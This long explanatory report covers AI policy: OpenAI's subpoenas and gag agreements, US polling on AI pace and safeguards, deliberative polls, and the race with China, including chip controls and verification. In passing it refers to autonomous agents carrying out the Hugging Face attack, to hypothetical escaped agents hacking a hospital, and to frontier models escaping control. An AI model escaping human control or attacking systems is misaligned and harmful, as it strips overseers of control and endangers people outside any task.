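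Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas that October. He noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit, and said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. Subpoenas are a normal part of litigation, and Musk owns a competing AI company, so it was reasonable to ask whether he was paying OpenAI's critics. Calvin said Musk was not paying them.

Kwon's explanation fits only part of what OpenAI demanded. OpenAI would learn little about whether Musk was paying Encode from messages to a legislator about a safety bill, and it could have asked about the payments directly. The explanation is weaker still for the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had taken no part in the lawsuit. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted information on everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists. He also said insurers later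 refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

Even a weak subpoena can be expensive for a nonprofit with a few employees, which has to find a lawyer, search its files and perhaps ask a judge to narrow the request. The cost of sending one is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. People who have talked to the nonprofit in confidence may also stop doing so. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", publicly criticized the tactic and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

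There is no proof that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, and the groups did not go quiet. Newsom signed SB 53, and Calvin was still criticizing the industry to reporters this summer. But a campaigner thinking of starting a similar group now has to budget for lawyers. OpenAI could have spared campaigners much of that expense by asking only about Musk.

### What employees may say

Employees often know about dangers before anyone else, and companies have more power over them than over outside critics. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

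Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had included promises not to criticize it, and said Anthropic would not enforce them. OpenAI's terms were harsher because they threatened shares that people already owned, but both companies had used money to keep people who knew how they worked from criticizing them.

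These agreements are the clearest case of an AI company discouraging people from speaking, because a promise of silence, unlike a subpoena, has no other plausible purpose. Companies can protect trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which lets a former employee say that safety work is underfunded as long as she doesn't reveal technical details.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns with outsiders. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly protects people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal. California's SB 53 has since filled part of this gap, but it does not protect employees who talk to a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, proposed broader federal protection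 in 2025.

Firings are harder for outsiders to judge without the company's internal records. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He says one reason was a memo he sent to the board about weak security, while OpenAI said he had leaked information and denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

Staff seem to speak more freely now. More than 1,100 of them signed this July's letter on pacing, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed a bill that would ban what their employers are trying to build. But signing a general statement is easier than objecting to a particular unreleased model. An engineer who thinks the next model is dangerous probably can't explain why in public without revealing confidential information, and she may not know whether she would keep her job if she tried.

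## What Americans say they want, in polls and after deliberation

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and nearly all want some kind of guardrail. It is much harder to tell from the polls which limit they would choose, because most questions don't describe a particular law or what people would have to give up for safety.

### The September polls

Two national polls began on September 24, twelve days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of one, conducted by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC. Of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was developing too quickly (76%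 compared with 54%).

About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older.

Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults a longer list of questions between September 24 and 27. Most of the results below are from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the result on choosing between safety and innovation is from International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

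| Subject | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) | 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| US guardrails for AI | 91% very or somewhat important | 7% not so important or not at all |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% support | 9% oppose |
| Safety or staying at the forefront of innovation | 81% safety | 14% innovation |
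| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none | 24% some or a lot |

In this poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Yet autonomous agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, which has strongly influenced the debate in Washington. Testing models before release could help with both dangers, but the proposed limits on companies' internal use of models are mainly meant to prevent loss of control.

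Both pollsters choose people at random instead of taking volunteers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, shows why that matters. In a poll anyone could sign up for, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did.

### How far off the numbers could be

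AP-NORC reports a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points for its poll of 2,140 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of at most 2.1 points at the usual 95% confidence level (1.96 × √(0.25/2,140)). The published margin is wider mainly because pollsters weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population, which reduces precision. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

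The share of all adults who think AI is developing too fast is probably between 61% and 67%. The Republican figure, 54%, is less certain. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, their margin of error would be about 5 points, so the true share could be between 49% and 59%. It is therefore safer to say, as Ortutay and Sanders do, that about half of Republicans share this view. The 22-point gap between the parties is much too large to be due to chance.

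These margins of error measure only the chance variation in who was sampled. Question wording can easily affect the results more.

### Similar questions, different answers

Both pollsters asked that week which party would do better on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42% of registered voters picked the Democrats and 29% the Republicans, while 13% volunteered that there was no difference. AP-NORC, which also counted people who trusted both parties equally or neither, found the Democrats ahead by only 23% to 21%. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither party.

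Democrats could cite one poll to claim a 13-point lead, while Republicans could cite the other to claim a tie. Some of the difference may be because AP-NORC surveyed all adults, not just registered voters. But the extra answer options probably explain most of it, because people who distrust both parties will often name the one they distrust less if a pollster gives them only two choices.

The share of people who favor AI overall also depends on whether a poll offers a middle answer. Pew offered one in June, and 37% said they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good. Roser compared these two surveys with others from Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos, and found more negative than positive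 answers in all five.

One pollster, HarrisX, got the opposite result. Of the 2,011 registered voters it interviewed in July, 56% had a favorable view of AI and 36% had an unfavorable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). People may think of the chatbot that helps them write emails when asked whether they view AI favorably, and of their jobs when asked about harm. They can like a product and still want strict rules for its makers.

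The figure on human survival needs the most careful interpretation. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could sensibly answer "somewhat concerned". Roser reasonably reads the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk, but they don't necessarily expect a catastrophe. The 38% who are very concerned are a better guide to how many people are alarmed.

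The 73% also cannot be compared with Quinnipiac's older question to measure a trend, because the two questions offered different answers. In 2023, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. A hopeful person with some worries would have said "help" then and "somewhat concerned" now without changing their mind.

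### What has changed since 2023

Public support for slowing AI development predates this summer's incidents. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72% of voters preferred slowing it down and 8% preferred speeding it up. In Pew's surveys, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one now. Nearly all of that change had happened by August 2023, when 52% were more concerned than excited, the same share as this June. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the obvious explanation.

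The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. So the Hugging Face attack and the alarm that followed do not seem to have changed what people expect AI to do to their own lives. But opposition to having a data center nearby rose from 65% to 72% between March and September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

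Views on AI have changed more within the parties than in the country as a whole. Pew found in 2021 that Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute found almost no gap, with 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thinking AI could eventually threaten the human race. By this June, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a September poll, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

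Trump is probably part of the reason, since many Republicans take their cue from him. More surprisingly, about half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, even though Trump wants to speed it up. Labow reports that only 31% of all adults approve of how he is handling AI.

### Agreeing with a safeguard and choosing one

The 91% who want guardrails are not a majority for any particular policy. Supporters of Sanders's ban can tell a pollster that guardrails are important, but so can people who think the White House accord is enough and voters who agree with Trump that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. Even the 86% who want independent standards have not said whether a company that fails them should have to publish the result, pay a fine or cancel the release.

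Quinnipiac's question about pace is more useful, because people had to pick one of four options. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, which is close to Sanders and Casar's pause. Another 47% chose to slow down, which is closer to Amodei's position. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, reporting on another September poll, also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These results give Amodei some support, but the polls didn't ask whether "slow down" meant Anthropic's 14-day wait or a delay of several years.

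A narrower ban may be more popular than a general pause. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This gives some support to the goal of the Statement on Superintelligence, but less to Sanders and Casar's bill, because the bill's definition of superintelligence might cover models that people already use.

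People also support more than one policy when pollsters ask about each separately. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. At least a third must have supported both, so campaigns for either policy could count them as supporters. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, which would be consistent, or they may have liked anything that sounded cautious.

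The verb in a poll question also affects the answers. In a 1940 experiment, 46% of Americans said the government should forbid public speeches against democracy, but 62% of a similar group said it should not allow them. The two policies are the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher. A pollster who asked whether the government should *ban* superintelligence would probably find less support for a ban than one who asked whether it should *allow* companies to build it.

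### Putting a price on safety

AP-NORC asked people to rate the government's goals one at a time. About 80% rated human control highly, and about the same share rated protecting workers highly, compared with about half for technological innovation. This is a reasonable way to find out what people care about, but because they could call every goal very important, the poll doesn't show whether they would give up human control to protect workers, or the reverse.

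Quinnipiac made respondents choose between safety and innovation, and 81% chose safety. But being at the forefront of innovation is an abstract benefit. Even the condition that standards might slow AI down is a drawback only for people who want AI to move faster. For the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, a slowdown would be a reason to support the standards.

A harder question is whether people would still want a safety test if it delayed a cancer drug by a year or eliminated a thousand jobs in their state. Mentioning a trade-off can change answers a lot. In 2023 AP-NORC found that only 38% of Americans would pay even $1 a month to fight climate change, although most believed it was happening. Support for AI limits might fall less, because many people also expect limits to protect their jobs, but these polls don't test that. They also don't show how people would weigh safety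 against staying ahead of China, which 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought important.

The same problem affects the finding that 71% of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Real candidates also differ on prices, abortion and immigration, so a voter can sincerely prefer strict AI rules without ever choosing a candidate because of them.

### What people think after studying the subject

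Most people answer a poll in seconds, often about something they have never had to decide. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed and now runs from Stanford University, is designed to measure what they would think with more time. A random sample answers a questionnaire and reads a balanced briefing. Participants then discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the questionnaire again. A control group that skips the discussions shows how much participants' opinions would have shifted anyway.

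Deliberation can shift opinions a lot. In 2019 the Stanford team brought 523 voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. Support among the Democrats there for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. Anyone relying on an 80% majority for an AI policy most people have just heard of should therefore be cautious, though discussion could equally make people want stricter limits.

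The Stanford team has also held deliberative polls on AI, but companies have paid for them. In October 2023 Meta funded one with 1,545 people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. By the end, majorities in all four countries thought AI's impact had been positive. Most were content for chatbots to behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Meta's next forum, in 2024, included no Americans. In 2025 the Stanford team worked with Meta and several other companies on a forum about AI agents, with participants from the United States and India.

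Meta paid for the 2023 deliberation, but Stanford has its own reputation to protect and the participants had no reason to please the company, so the funding does not make the results false. However, people who spend hours discussing how chatbots should behave are likely to assume that companies will keep building them. The positive answers also came before the Hugging Face attack. They suggest that discussion need not make people more hostile to AI, but they provide almost no evidence about public support for a pause or a licensing requirement.

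In early 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters. Each voter read a short briefing and judged arguments for and against each proposal before giving an opinion. Of those surveyed, 81% favored making AI programs pass a government test before use, including 76% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats, and 77% favored letting the government audit programs already in use.

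This is the best evidence that people still support testing after reading the arguments against it, but it has limits. The voters read alone and never had to defend their views. The proposals concerned AI that makes decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and health care, not the risk that a frontier model might escape control. About four in five supported both the test and the audit, so even these better-informed voters did not choose between them.

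In 2019, a British public health research center and the country's data protection regulator gave two citizens' juries of 18 people each five days to consider when an AI system should have to explain its decisions. The jurors had to choose between explanations and accuracy, because explainable systems would be less accurate. Although they wanted explanations in general, they generally preferred accuracy for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, where an error might kill a patient. For hiring and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy.

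Supporters of strict limits on frontier AI should take the jurors' decision seriously, because opponents of those limits also warn of lost medical benefits. But a system that can't explain a diagnosis puts one patient at risk, while a frontier model that escapes control could harm people who never used it. The jurors might have decided differently if the risk had fallen on everyone.

American panels on AI have also been small. In 2023 the Center for New Democratic Processes, a Minnesota nonprofit, convened 40 people to consider high-risk uses of AI. Even a random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a panel that size is more useful for learning people's reasons than for measuring how many hold each view.

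### Whether the public has been shut out

Federal policy on AI has not followed public opinion. Most voters already wanted AI to slow down in 2023, and Congress still has not passed a law requiring a slowdown. That gap alone does not prove that the government or the industry kept anyone out of the debate, because politicians can safely ignore a majority whose members vote on other issues. Large majorities have supported background checks on all gun buyers for many years, for example, and Congress has not required those either. The secret testing framework and OpenAI's subpoenas are much better evidence of resistance to debate.

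It is also unclear how much power people want for themselves. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. But people can want a say without wanting to make the decision themselves. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, people's top choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. AI companies came fourth. A citizens' assembly might therefore have to earn the public's trust, just as a new regulator would.

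Sanders's complaint that nobody asked the public is more persuasive if it means nobody asked properly. Pollsters have asked Americans whether they are worried, and Meta has asked some of them how chatbots should talk. None of the deliberative exercises described here had people choose among a pause, a waiting period, a license and the voluntary accord after seeing the likely drawbacks of each. Stanford's method could handle that question, but the sponsors would have to include people who disagree about the answer, and they would need to agree on the briefing before anyone voted.

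## Whether limits would hand the lead to China

Opponents of limits on frontier AI most often argue that China will win if American companies slow down. Speaker Mike Johnson used this argument against a moratorium, and Landemore and Tang call it American labs' and officials' main argument against binding rules. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

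The argument that limits would hand the lead to China holds only if China is close enough to catch up during a slowdown and would keep racing while American companies wait. A Chinese promise to slow down would also have to be impossible to verify, since otherwise the two countries could slow down together.

Much depends on what "winning" means. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) will gain a strategic advantage over everyone else. A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI systems soon build their own successors, because each advance would speed up the next. But companies would also be most likely to lose control of AI in that situation. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a short delay matters much less. In either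 case, a short lead in hacking could still matter in a war. But it is hard to argue both that a few months' lead will determine the course of the century and that fear of AI is a hoax.

### How far behind China is

China's best models are probably close behind America's, though the people who say so have a stake in the matter. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), then head of national security policy at Anthropic, said Chinese labs were staying "right on our heels". Anthropic believes the United States is ahead but warns that it may not have long to secure that lead. The company wants tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to chips, which gives it a reason to make those labs sound threatening. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators go further, saying Washington sought talks on AI because it fears that Beijing is gaining the advantage.

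Outsiders can compare only the models they can use. American companies have stronger models they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. Each month of a gap also represents more progress than it used to. If other leading companies have sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, a three-month gap now represents about as much progress as a six-month gap did two years ago.

People on both sides acknowledge that China is further behind in computing power. Chhabra referred to its labs' "deficit in compute". CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were the "most severe problem". He expected tighter American controls to widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. These remarks don't show how large the computing gap is, and one company could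 still gather enough chips for a large training run despite a national shortage.

### How fast it would catch up

One explanation for how Chinese companies stay close with fewer chips is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company can put millions of questions to an American chatbot and train its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce them from scratch. Chhabra accused Chinese labs of using distillation to "freeload" on American research and make up for their lack of computing power.

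Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a Chinese lab's progress comes from copying and how much from its own research.

If Chinese labs do depend heavily on distillation, the argument that limits would hand China the lead is weaker. A company that depends on copying will struggle to overtake the company it copies, and an unreleased American model is much harder to copy. Slowing American releases would then slow China as well. Officials who believe that China depends on American models therefore have less reason to believe that it would race ahead without them.

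Suppose, for illustration, that American companies lead by three months and a law halves their rate of progress. If China keeps its current pace, it catches up in six months. If it slows by a quarter because there is less to copy, it takes a year. If it slows by half, it never catches up. If the American lead were six months, China would need a year even without slowing down.

Export controls give the United States another way to keep its lead while slowing down. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese executives have admitted that this hurts. CSIS quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. These statements are good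 evidence because executives have little reason to advertise such a weakness, but they are old.

Beijing usually replies that controls push Chinese companies to build their own chips, a view Asia Times described in July as the consensus among Chinese commentators. Huawei's Ascend chips already run some Chinese models, but answering users demands less of a chip than training a frontier model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy under license, while it tried to develop its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

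The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again on November 16, extending them to chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies can rent. In June, Feith (2026), a former official on Trump's National Security Council, had urged senators to preserve the controls and discussed smuggling and loopholes. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, in which democracies either build a commanding lead by tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation, or let China nearly catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, since Chinese models are among its cheapest competitors. It is still right on the narrow point that a country short of chips will find it harder to exploit a rival's pause.

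Whether the United States would keep its lead after a short, one-time delay depends on how many months ahead it is, but a shortage of chips would make it hard for China to get far ahead afterwards. A long slowdown that applied only to American companies would be a serious risk. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing is possible without giving up any of the American lead, and his third step, a global agreement, is meant to cover the longer period.

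### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

Whether two rivals can slow down together depends on what each would gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of this problem, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt instead. In a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves for the hare only if he thinks the others are about to leave.

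Landemore and Tang argue that the United States and China would both gain more by slowing frontier AI to a safe pace together than by racing for a temporary lead, since a race could end in disaster even for the country that is winning.

Numbers make the difference clearer. The payoffs in this table are invented, and higher is better.

| A country's choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
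|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Pace, with early warning from inspectors | 4 | 2 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will keep its word. In the stag hunt, racing always yields 3, while pacing yields 4*p* on average. Pacing is the better choice only if a country is more than 75% sure of its rival, which is a lot of trust to ask of Washington and Beijing.

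Inspection lowers the requirement by reducing the loss from misjudging the rival, even though it doesn't make the rival any more honest. If inspectors notice quickly that the rival is racing, the country that paced can speed up again before it has lost much, and its payoff rises from 0 to 2. The expected payoff from pacing is then 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, which reaches 3 when *p* is 50%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not make pacing the better choice. If a country believes its rival will pace with probability *p*, racing has an expected score of 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Even a country certain that its rival will pace gets 5 points by racing and only 4 by pacing. With early warning, racing is still better by one point at every level of trust.

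But inspection could also reduce the gain from cheating, because the other country would respond sooner. If that cut the payoff from 5 to 3.5 for racing while the rival slows down, cheating would no longer beat a shared slowdown, and the game would become a stag hunt. With early warning, each side would need to be about 67% sure that the other would slow down before doing so itself. Inspection can therefore make a shared slowdown workable even in what began as a prisoner's dilemma, but only if it is quick enough to remove most of the gain from cheating.

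Which game fits depends on how dangerous each government thinks frontier AI is. A president who believes that a country racing alone would control a superintelligence and could use it to dictate terms will value racing alone above 4, while one who expects that country to lose control will value it far lower. Trump's talk of beating China and Feith's insistence that America "must win the AI race with China" both sound like the prisoner's dilemma. So does Anthropic's hope for a commanding democratic lead, although Amodei also wants cooperation on safety. Landemore and Tang describe the payoffs leaders would see if they took the danger seriously, but most leaders in Washington don't yet talk that way.

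Pacing together would also tend to keep the United States ahead, so China might value it at only 3.5 and would then need to be 86% sure of American restraint before joining. Amodei's combination of safety talks and strict chip controls is likely to make Beijing suspicious. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry. China might ask for chips in return for slowing down, but supplying them would take away the advantage that allows the United States to slow down.

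Landemore and Tang add that American companies are racing each other inside a larger race between the United States and China. The companies cite China as a reason not to slow down for each other's sake, so an agreement with China would take away their best excuse.

### Checking that the other side has slowed down

Arms control has good and bad precedents for inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The 1972 convention on biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons program after signing it.

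A large AI data center is easy to find because it needs so much power and cooling, but from outside it looks the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model, and the company would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would take some of the chips, compare the snapshots with the record and repeat small parts of the training to check that the results matched. They would also track who owned advanced chips, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

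This would work best for large training runs on known hardware. It would miss smuggled chips and better training methods that got more from the permitted computing power. Inspectors might also learn secrets worth stealing. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence even though it had invited METR in, and it would hardly show more to Chinese inspectors. A workable system would probably have to reveal to the other government only whether a company had kept within a limit.

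How quickly inspectors can detect cheating matters as much as what they can access. If the lead is only a few months, annual inspections could uncover cheating long after the lead had changed hands.

Engineers have not finished building the tools to verify an agreement. In a July letter, which more than 1,300 people have now signed, AI staff asked the government to support that work, among other things. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo says such tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability. That seems sensible even for people who oppose slowing down now, because preparing to verify an agreement does not commit anyone to signing one.

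### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China already regulates its own AI companies. Since 2023, it has required them to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. These checks mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits for safety reasons. But they show that a country can require approval before release and still have competitive AI companies.

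The two governments held their first AI dialogue of this presidency in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This put AI on senior officials' agenda, but it also put safety in the same talks as tariffs, so either side might trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

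Within hours, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by" November, while China said "in" November. The White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

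The channel could be useful without slowing AI development in either country. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But the statements do not define an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they also don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such details affect how an attack is handled. In California, for example, the state office that receives incident reports decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet its threshold.

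Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi risks little by taking this position, since the country that is behind has less to lose from a call for caution. Still, his position casts doubt on the claim that the United States would slow down if China did. Chinese companies may also be under some pressure to take safety seriously. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to dismiss safety as a side issue.

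Bessent announced the most specific result after returning home, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's official account reports only a general call by Xi for human control.

| Subject | Who put it in writing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in September | Any mention of slowing down |
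| Channel for incidents | Both governments, in September | Which incidents count and who must report them |
| Keeping AI under human control | China, in November | How, and whether the United States has agreed |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Not clear; Bessent announced it on CNBC | How it would work |

The entry on human control comes from Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the Russian version of China's official account. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

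In a November 24 commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri suggested that the US and Chinese governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That is a more promising subject than speed, because each country could set its own tests and compare them with the other's without giving up any lead it has. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
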